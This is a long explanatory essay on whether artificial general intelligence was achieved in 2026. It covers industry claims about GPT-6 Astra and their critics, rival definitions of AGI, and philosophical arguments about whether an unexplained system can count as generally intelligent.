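# Has artificial general intelligence been achieved? Operational tests and untestable definitions

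## What does AGI mean, and who says that it has arrived?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does only one thing, though perhaps superbly. A person can do sums, calm an angry customer and learn a card game in an afternoon, and an AGI would have a similar range. The field has not agreed on a more exact definition. For decades this mattered little, because no machine came close to meeting any definition. In 2026, senior people in the industry said that AGI had arrived, while others looked at the same systems and test results and denied it.

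### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then, usually, train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Its main selling point was "computer use", the ability to work through a browser, a spreadsheet or an online form roughly as a person would. At the launch briefing, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Axios took the headline of *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) from his parting words to the reporters.

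Brockman quickly hedged this claim. He left it "up to the reader" whether Astra qualifies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which drew on the Washington Post. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, cites a report from The New Stack in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked there whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it) and that it was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports him saying that AGI came in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once expected. In an interview from just before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman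 About Astra and Alignment*, he said that OpenAI would cross most people's threshold "somewhere in there", perhaps with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

It is unclear how far OpenAI shares its president's view. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote that OpenAI itself says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the launch materials make no such formal claim, and Brockman's answer about the contract supports that account. The safest reading is that he gave a personal opinion and some of the coverage reported it as a company announcement.

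Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote on social media on the Monday after the launch that "AGI has arrived". Denials followed within days. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected two from Australia. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, on the grounds that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, her reason supports withholding judgment more than denying the claim, whereas evidence could prove Walsh wrong.

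OpenAI was celebrating Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems). The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term".

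Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for LLMs, answered Huang by citing ten varied tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They had said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. His reply appears in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the most systematic response of the month. The society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It first found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

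The coverage of the briefing supports that finding. OpenAI already had definitions of AGI. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company has said "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Brockman could have argued that Astra meets either definition, but he used neither, which is a little odd and meant that nobody could show him to be wrong. As Business Standard notes, the charter wording would have required him to show that Astra is capable across many kinds of work and can do the work without a person directing each step.

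### Earlier and later claims

September's claims had precedents. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, formerly Google's director of research, published an essay in Noema magazine titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". Their main evidence was that current language models performed competently on tasks they had not been trained for. They predicted that later generations would regard those models as the first true AGIs, much as people now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

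Agüera y Arcas still holds the view, and he explained why to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. To do well at the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word, a model has to acquire grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete" because a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity along the way. In people, brain damage can take away speech and leave chess and arithmetic intact. He argues that LLMs have no such clean separation, so the range of things one can ask of them is open-ended. On this account, AGI arrived when models "started to have language", years before Astra.

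Within a week or so, Marcus (2023) and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, accusing their two opponents of shifting the goalposts. They noted that the models could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or avoid making things up. They also argued by analogy that a mechanism developed for one purpose often turns out to serve others. Graphics chips came from video games and now train neural networks, and the World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers, yet nobody calls either a general intelligence.

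The list of failures is now out of date. Five-digit multiplication is a weak objection to a model that, according to OpenAI, scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The analogy holds up better, but it shows only that being useful beyond its original purpose is not enough to make a system generally intelligent. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much skill to demand. Both wanted breadth, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted competence, while Marcus and Davis wanted reliability. Marcus and Davis asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped bring the term AGI into use, and they report that he agreed the essay had lowered the standard.

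Huang had made this claim before. In March 2026, Lex Fridman, interviewing him on his podcast, defined AGI as an AI that could run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang said, as Geo News (2026) reported. His examples were an AI agent that produces a viral web series, a digital influencer or a short-lived app with millions of users. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". That caveat takes back much of the claim, and a company that is only briefly popular is a generous reading of "successful". The March claim also conflicts with what he wrote in September, that AGI had arrived with Astra, unless he had changed what he meant by AGI.

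Others claimed in early 2026 that AGI had arrived. An essay in Nature argued that current LLMs already had human-level intelligence, and enthusiasts on social media said much the same about the coding agents of the time. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* rejected the claim. He agreed that the systems were superhuman at reading and recall and expert at coding tasks that take several hours, but found that they were still worse than almost anyone at running a project for several days, navigating visually, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over periods longer than about a week. Some of those gaps have since narrowed. Astra's computer use addresses one of Todd's complaints, that models still often failed at simple web navigation.

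By November, part of the argument had moved from AGI to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and all the main ones were successful. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not yet recognised the problem as solved. Elon Musk declared on 22 November that superintelligence was here. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence, so the AGI Society's complaint applies to him too.

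Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Musk the same day in a post printed in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while carmakers have billions of hours of training data and still no car that drives itself in all conditions. He added that no robot can do what an eight-year-old does without prior training. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. This objection is fair, because how much practice a teenager needs depends on whether the count begins at the first driving lesson or at birth.

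Of the November statements, Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, comes closest to meeting the AGI Society's standard. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He noted that this excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. He then gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several assignments. It designed a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had produced it. It also wrote a research paper on company registration fees that, on a first read, was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, and the model skipped the preregistration he had asked for. His verdict was "almost",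 or "Jagged AGI", where jagged means very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. This is one man's judgement on tasks he chose himself, but a reader who disagrees can see what to dispute. Mollick added that if AGI means consistently running a business without help, which is close to Fridman's definition, then it has probably not arrived.

Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% that month, Inc. Russia reports, which implies that he does not think it has arrived. Altman, on stage at an Amazon conference on 1 December, called OpenAI's next class of models the smartest thing humanity will know of in the universe. Business Standard's account, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), does not mention AGI.

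### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of the implications of fully automated military production and operations. The phrase did not catch on until Legg and Ben Goertzel reintroduced it around 2002, apparently without reference to Gubrud. In 2007, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a collection of papers. Many accounts credit Legg, Goertzel or both with coining the term. Todd dates it to Goertzel around 2007, and Marcus and Davis name Goertzel and Legg.

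That circle used the word "general" to signal a return to AI's old ambition. During a long slump in the 1990s, respectable researchers had retreated to well-defined subproblems, and anyone who talked about building real thinking machines, Goertzel told Musser, was taken for "a nutcase". The term did not set a threshold for success. The best-known definition of the period, given by Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, does not mention humans and describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Intelligence in this sense is a matter of degree, so a bacterium could have a little and a person a good deal more. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

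The AI laboratories added a comparison with human ability to the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter measures machines against people at paid work. "Levels of AGI", published in 2023 by Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems on two separate scales: how many tasks they can do, and how well they do them compared with skilled adults. A pocket calculator outperforms any person at arithmetic but can do little else, while the early LLMs could attempt many tasks but were barely articulate. This distinction clarifies the 2023 disagreement between Agüera y Arcas and his critics. He was claiming that AI systems could do a wide range of tasks, and they were denying that the systems could do such a range respectably well.

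Todd concedes that any line on these two continuous scales is in one sense arbitrary, but he thinks the human level marks a change in consequences. A machine with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool that makes its users more productive. One that can do nearly everything a person can would in effect add to the supply of workers, including researchers, and economic growth or science might then speed up enormously. If he is right and a supposed AGI leaves the world much as it was, that is a reason to doubt that it is AGI. But the argument depends on a forecast, and it works only for definitions that require the whole human range of abilities. The breadth that Agüera y Arcas had in mind does not imply such large effects.

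The term has also come to mean something more demanding. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now use it mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious.

### What a definition can count as the achievement

The definitions in circulation differ in wording, but more deeply in what they treat as the thing achieved. They fall into five families.

| What counts | The idea | An example |
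|---|---|---|
| Performance across tasks | A system is an AGI if it does a wide range of tasks at least as well as people do. | DeepMind's "competent AGI": as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Economic substitution | A system is an AGI if it could replace people in most paid work. | OpenAI's charter |
| A human-like ability profile | A system is an AGI if it reaches the human level on each of the separate abilities that make up human cognition. | A 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and others, which lists ten abilities and puts GPT-5 at 57% of the human level overall |
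| Efficiency of learning | A system is an AGI if it picks up new skills from as little experience as a person needs. | Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the whole internet |
| The right inner process | A system is an AGI only if it produces its behaviour in the right way, however good the behaviour is. | The suggestion in Marcus that true AGI might depend on planning with detailed, lasting models of the world |

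Much of the disagreement in the record above is between people using definitions from different rows. Musk was impressed by a performance, the proof of a famous conjecture, and LeCun responded by criticizing how much practice machines need. Both could be right about their facts. Goertzel said that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, which is a judgment about performance, and that it lacks a creative spark, which is closer to a judgment about process.

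Definitions within the same family can also disagree, as those based on learning efficiency do. ARC Prize counts the moves a player needs in ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that come without instructions. Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels, so by that measure it learns a new game more efficiently than most people. Bach counts the text that Astra consumed in training, and by that measure it looks extremely inefficient.

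Johnson found similar problems in both of OpenAI's formulas. "Economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation, institutions and whatever a society chooses to reward, so a change in the labour market could make a machine an AGI, or stop it from being one, without any change in the machine itself. "Generally smarter than humans" leaves open which humans, at what, and with which tools. The same questions apply to definitions in the performance family. DeepMind tries to answer them by naming skilled adults and a percentile, but "a wide range" of tasks is still imprecise. The ten-ability list is the most definite of these definitions, but Todd doubts that a full score on it would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to build a benchmark for.

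### Testing, defining and explaining

In the Stratechery interview, Brockman recalls reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence as a young programmer. In his retelling, Turing saw that "intelligent" had no clear meaning, so he asked instead whether a person conversing with a machine and another human could tell which was which. Brockman correctly calls this an "operational definition", which specifies a procedure and the result that decides whether a word applies. For example, a bath could be defined as hot if a thermometer in it reads above 40 degrees. Later in the interview, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" for which people have their own definitions, and he did not offer an operational one.

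Turing's procedure is also a behavioural test: the result depends only on what a system does, not on how it does it. Operational definitions are often behavioural, but they need not be. A definition could count a machine as intelligent only if an inspection of its internals found a certain kind of structure, and that definition would be operational as long as the inspection had clear rules.

Brockman leans towards a behavioural definition. His interviewer suggested that real AGI might require an LLM that goes on learning, rather than one that writes notes to itself and reads them back. Brockman called the difference a detail. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, not whether its memory sits in the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in a scratchpad. People who define AGI by its inner processes would say that this difference is the whole issue.

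They want, at least in part, a mechanistic explanation, an account of the internal steps by which a system produces its output. This is different from understanding the output itself, though the two are easily confused. OpenAI used one of its models to optimise the design of a chip, and a month before a deadline the engineers had to choose between studying the model's changes and letting it find further improvements. They could verify that the design was correct, so they let it run. Afterwards they read through the changes and recognised a number of them from their own list of things to try. By then they understood the chip, but they could not have learned from reading the design how the network had arrived at those changes.

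A model's behaviour in a test also depends on its harness, the software around it that supplies memory, tools and a way to make moves. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* presents the higher figure as suspect because rival developers cannot use the same software. Business Standard is less critical and compares the second harness to a person remembering what they have just tried. The model was the same in both cases, so a claim about Astra is incomplete unless it specifies the harness. Todd had already considered a related argument, that the raw intelligence for AGI exists and only the scaffolding is missing. He thought some of the gaps were in raw skill, but even if they were not, scaffolding that nobody has built cannot make anything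 an AGI today.

### Three questions that run together

Arguments over whether AGI has arrived usually involve three questions: what AGI is, what would be evidence of it, and whether a particular system has it. Brockman and Huang gave a verdict on a system without saying what AGI means or what would be evidence of it. ARC Prize addressed the evidence question when it said that a top score on its benchmark would not prove AGI. Johnson's objection concerns the meaning of AGI. Walsh takes a position on all three questions. He treats AGI as matching the whole of human cognition, doubts that any single test could establish that, and expects Astra to fall short in ways a child would notice.

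The AGI Society caught one way to get the verdict wrong, which is to treat what several systems can do together as something one of them can do alone. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids and pose one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it, but readers could easily have credited Astra with the whole result.

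Some people also say that a system is not an AGI if it does surprising things for reasons nobody can explain. This could be a claim about meaning, that the definition of AGI requires a system's behavior to be explicable. It could also be a claim about evidence, that an unexplained feat proves nothing about the system that performed it.

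## If nobody can explain what a system does, does that show it is not AGI?

People who deny that a model is an AGI because nobody can explain its abilities tend to say so in a sentence and move on. Written out as an argument, the thought would be:

1. The system's abilities surprised the people who built it.
2. Nobody can say how the system produces them.
3. Nobody can build a general intelligence without first having a theory of how general intelligence works.
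4. So this system is not a general intelligence.

This argument combines claims made by different people. The first line comes from researchers who train large models, who have reported many abilities they did not foresee. Most people in the field accept the second, because interpretability research, the study of a trained network's internals, has so far explained only parts of how these models work. People disagree about the third. The physicist David Deutsch holds it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued for something close to it in 2007. A former AI researcher put it as a question in the blog post *The Better AI Gets, the Further We Seem from AGI* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that the industry was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, and the blogger asked whether it should have started by trying to understand intelligence.

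The third line does not follow from the second. Someone could understand how intelligence works in general and still be unable to trace what one enormous network is doing, much as a geneticist can understand heredity without knowing how a particular collie's genes make it herd sheep. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to add that the builders had no theory of intelligence at all. That is probably true, or nearly true, of today's builders, so the argument depends on the claim that the theory has to come first.

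### Why Deutsch thinks that theory has to come first

Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, has no doubt that machines could think. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carried in abridged form, he argued that the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate whatever any physical object does. A brain is a physical object, so some program would do what a brain does. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a reply on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, argues more simply that if a brain can do it, presumably a machine can. Yet Deutsch thought the search for this program had made no progress in sixty years.

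On the forum LessWrong, one reader objected in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* that probabilistic graphical models, which let a program reason about uncertain causes, had been an important advance. Deutsch would probably not have counted them as progress toward AGI. One point of a talk that Deutsch and Siskin recorded in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* was that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

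He thinks the field lacks an account of creativity, by which he means the ability to produce new explanations. He agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, in which people guess at explanations and then look for errors in them. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its parts without ruining it. A myth that blames winter on a grieving goddess is easy to vary, because another goddess with another grievance would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis can't be swapped for something else in the same way. According to *AGI and the beginning of infinity*, a Substack essay on his ideas, he also counts the theory of gravity as a good explanation.

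Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that engineers can't develop an AGI the way they develop a chess program, by defining success in advance, testing each version and keeping the improvements. He says an AGI has no "fixed, testable criterion for what shall be a successful output for a given input". It might decline to play chess, give up a win for the sake of an interesting position, or invent a different game. Designers improved chess programs by confining them ever more narrowly to lines of play that lead to a win, but an AGI must be free to think the thoughts that this confinement removes. He concludes that AGI researchers will have to drop the usual technique of defining an objective and training a program to meet it.

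They would instead have to understand creativity well enough to write it down. Deutsch suspects that this may take only a single idea, since humans have the ability and apes do not, and human and chimpanzee DNA differ only slightly. But it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) quotes him as saying that people who hope to manage without that idea are "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough".

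Deutsch's argument is better than the complaint that models are mysterious, because it gives a reason why training should fail to produce a general intelligence, and that reason would hold even if somebody completely explained the trained models. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) concluded that deep learning could go a long way by fitting large datasets but would never achieve the kind of extrapolation that scientific theories do. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not refute this, since proving a conjecture that somebody else has stated differs from coming up with a new theory of nature, but the claim that deep learning will never get there looks bolder than it did in 2020.

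Deutsch's best-known line on the subject, "If you can't program it, you haven't understood it", supports the argument less than it seems to. It comes from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and is also the title of a short 2024 blog post. The post sets it beside a later passage in which he says that AI has stalled because nobody understands how creativity works, and that programming it will not be difficult once somebody does. The argument about AGI requires a different claim, that people cannot build a thing they have not understood. That claim does not follow from Deutsch's line, and beer is a counterexample, since brewers made it for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast does.

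Deutsch has also said what would change his mind. Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, drawing on a Business Insider report, recounts a conversation he had with Altman on 24 September 2025, with Altman in Berlin and Deutsch on the line from Oxford. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had figured out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravitation. The model could tell the story of how it did so, what problems it had been thinking about and why it chose that one, but it "still just looked like a language model output", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* quotes him.

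Deutsch answered that this would be convincing evidence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He said that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". A model that had only solved a problem set by others would therefore be a weaker case. The Riemann hypothesis is one such problem, since mathematicians considered it important long before any model worked on it.

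Altman's example doesn't require OpenAI to know how GPT-8 works. If Deutsch accepts it as evidence, he allows that a general intelligence might come out of a process nobody had a theory of, and that people could recognise it by what it did and what it told them. This fits his 2019 essay, where he shares Turing's supposition that "we'll know an AGI when we see one". He seems to treat the need for a theory as a very confident prediction about engineering, one that a good enough result could overturn. The weak part of the test is the story, because it is also output, and a model trained on thousands of scientists' memoirs could produce a convincing account of its motives whether or not the account was true.

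### The machines that learned to add

Yudkowsky made his case with a parable, *Artificial Addition* (2007), in which people can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators rely on tables of sums that experts type in, and fail on any number outside the table. To improve them, some people want to enter more facts or let the machine gather them from the web, while others want to copy evolution or wait for a computer as powerful as the brain. One person recommends neural networks because "you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them". In the parable, nobody tries the one thing that would help, which is to find out what addition is. Yudkowsky concludes that "until you know your idea will work, it won't", and compares these people to people shooting blindfolded at a distant target.

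Neural networks can learn to add without anyone programming a procedure for it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that GPT-3, an early large language model, got all its two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit ones after being shown a few worked examples. The team searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so GPT-3 was mostly not reciting memorized answers. It got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right, and someone who understood carrying would do better, so one could doubt that it had learned addition properly. But later models did much better using the same general method.

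Training works because the procedure measures the error after each guess at the next word and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. Engineers need a measure of success, but they do not need to know how the network will achieve it. Yudkowsky's rule is therefore false for any task that has such a measure. For general intelligence, the dispute depends on Deutsch's claim that no such measure exists. Engineers can measure how well a network predicts text, but the two sides disagree about whether improving those predictions leads to general intelligence.

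A commenter under *Artificial Addition* wrote that shooting at random is more likely to hit than not shooting at all. Another replied that with AGI even a near miss could be very unfortunate, so nobody should shoot before understanding enough to aim. That reply is still a good argument for caution, but it has no bearing on whether somebody has already built AGI.

### Minds that nobody designed

Evolution produced human intelligence without any theory, which is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a theory must come first. Deutsch himself calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting in the universe. He also considers whether researchers could evolve AGIs from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objects that if the experiment succeeded, it would be the most immoral in history because of the suffering along the way, but he does not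 argue that it would have to fail.

Deutsch's own account of human evolution complicates his argument. He thinks that brains evolved to preserve culture by copying what the elders did. He argues that almost nobody invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years, so inventing useful things can hardly have been the advantage that natural selection favoured. Copying a complex skill takes creativity, because the learner has to guess at explanations of what each step is for. On this account, pressure to imitate produced minds that could do much more than imitate.

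The training of an LLM also begins with imitation, of human text. Deutsch would presumably answer that the model is only "aping", his word for copying without understanding, which animals do using inborn tricks. But he also holds that such copying works only for behaviour of very limited complexity, and the behaviour of current models is not simple. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it led to people who take vows of celibacy. The parallel does not show that any model thinks, but it makes it hard to maintain that training towards a fixed goal can never produce a mind with goals of its own.

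A defender of the argument can still argue that a company is unlikely to produce AGI without understanding how it works, because evolution needed billions of years and a vast number of organisms to do so. This is reasonable, but companies start from a much better position because they train models on text that already contains the results of human thought. That training also raises Deutsch's question, from *The Beginning of Infinity*, of whether an impressive program created the knowledge in its output or the programmer put it there. Nobody can quickly answer that for a model trained on a large part of what people have written.

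Turing expected people to build intelligent machines without fully understanding how they work. In his 1950 paper he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, and he wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing considered the teacher's ignorance normal for a machine that learns, and he thought it counted against the view that machines can do only what we know how to order them to do.

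A system could be generally intelligent even if its makers cannot explain what it does. If OpenAI's engineers cannot say how Astra solves a problem, Astra might still understand the problem deeply, or not at all. Parents do not know how a child's brain acquires grammar, but the child still learns to talk. Deutsch himself writes that making an AGI would be much more like raising a child than like any other programming task. According to the Oxford Martin School, he also says in "Creative Blocks" that no brain on Earth is close to knowing what brains do, so if the lack of an explanation ruled out general intelligence, it would rule it out in humans too.

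### Who was surprised?

The idea that surprise matters has a long history. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical general-purpose computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. In 1950 Turing replied in part that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had done his own calculations in a hurry. He expected the objection that such surprise comes from the person and reflects no credit on the machine. He answered that known rules can still lead to surprising results, because people do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it.

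Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and two colleagues called Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* (reprinted in part in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, 2020). They argued that a computer may do something unintended because its programmers were careless or a part failed, and that nobody should call that origination.

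An engineer's surprise at a system's output does not show whether the system is intelligent, because surprise depends on what the observer expected. The same chess move may amaze a beginner and bore a grandmaster. Deutsch, however, holds that a true AGI would have to be surprising, because nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think without running it. A system whose makers could foresee everything it would do would therefore fail his standard.

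From 2022 to 2024, AI researchers had a more technical argument about surprise. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then the scores rose sharply.

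In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo asked how much of the jump came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and the scorer gives credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time would complete the task about once in a thousand attempts, so a test of a hundred questions would most likely record a zero. At 80% a step, it would complete the task 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and at 95%, 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Improving from 80% to 95% a step therefore raises the score more than fivefold.

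When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, they also found that the smaller models scored better than chance. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under only two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

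Later work did not fully support either side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even under smooth scoring. Schaeffer returned to the question with other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which traced part of the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answers. A forecaster has to predict how much probability a model will put on each wrong option as well as on the right one.

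The outcome matters less for AGI than the intensity of the dispute suggests. If the jump comes from strict scoring, the larger model is still more useful, because a customer who needs all ten steps gets them 60% of the time instead of 11%. If the jump is real, the forecasters' trend line was wrong. Neither result would explain how a model does arithmetic. People can also predict something without being able to explain it, as harbour towns did with tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides.

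### A test that rewards mystery

In 2001 Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test in which the lack of an explanation counts in a machine's favour. They complained in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* that Turing's test had led to programs whose makers knew they were only fooling people. In their replacement, an artificial agent passes, roughly, if its human designer cannot explain how it produced its output. According to Vice, the output must also come from processes the agent can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke.

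A program can surprise its programmers and still fail the Lovelace test. Robert Marks, a computer engineer who favours the test, says that programs often give results nobody anticipated. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, he writes that the test depends on whether the programmer can explain the result afterwards. A bug that baffled a team for a week would fail if they then traced it to a misplaced bracket.

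Read literally, though, the test is now far too easy, because almost any neural network would pass it. Marks asked Bringsjord about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten a world champion with a move that went against all convention. According to Mind Matters' second *Thinking Machines?* article (2020), Bringsjord granted that such systems are black boxes and so meet one of his criteria. (Marks directs the centre behind Mind Matters, and the centre promotes the view that humans are exceptional.) But Bringsjord denied that they pass the test, because Go has exact rules and a program with enough time could find perfect play by a known method. Keeping a car in its lane, he argued, is also a simple function, even if nobody can see how the network approximates it. Writing a novel would be different, because nobody has an algorithm for it.

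This amendment is sensible, but Bringsjord's judgement now depends mainly on the kind of task, and the designers' ignorance is only one of several conditions. His reason for excluding AlphaGo does not exclude LLMs, which write stories and essays for which nobody has an algorithm in his sense. He said that he would take notice of a novel "of the right sort", once he had checked that nobody had stored it, or passages of it, in the machine beforehand. Deciding whether a model has written such a novel requires literary judgement. When the AGI Society compared Astra with the proposed tests, it entered only "Prior GPT evidence" for the Lovelace Test, so it offered no new result for Astra itself.

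Bringsjord told Mind Matters that machine learning had made it necessary to update the test. He would now appeal to an ideal observer with total command of everything that went into the system. If even that observer cannot explain what the system does, he said, "we are dealing with something truly astonishing". But an observer with total command of a neural network could work through every multiplication and arrive at the output. If that counts as an explanation, no ordinary computer program can ever pass. If an explanation must be short enough for a person to follow, the test needs a limit on its length. Bringsjord might accept that no program can pass, since he has co-written a book arguing that human cognition goes beyond anything computable.

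In the interview, he says that no neuroscientist has any idea how a page of *The Witches of Eastwick* came out of John Updike's brain, and that a machine whose output was equally unexplained would deserve our attention. The argument against AGI counts the same kind of ignorance against the machine. Both views make the verdict depend on what scientists can explain. If researchers fully explained Astra, it would lose its claim to pass the Lovelace Test and its critics would lose their second premise, although nothing about Astra would have changed.

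### What ignorance is worth as evidence

Whether our inability to explain a system counts for or against its being general, or not at all, depends on how likely that inability would be if the system were general and how likely if it were narrow. By Bayes' theorem, the updated odds that the system is general equal the prior odds multiplied by the first probability and divided by the second.

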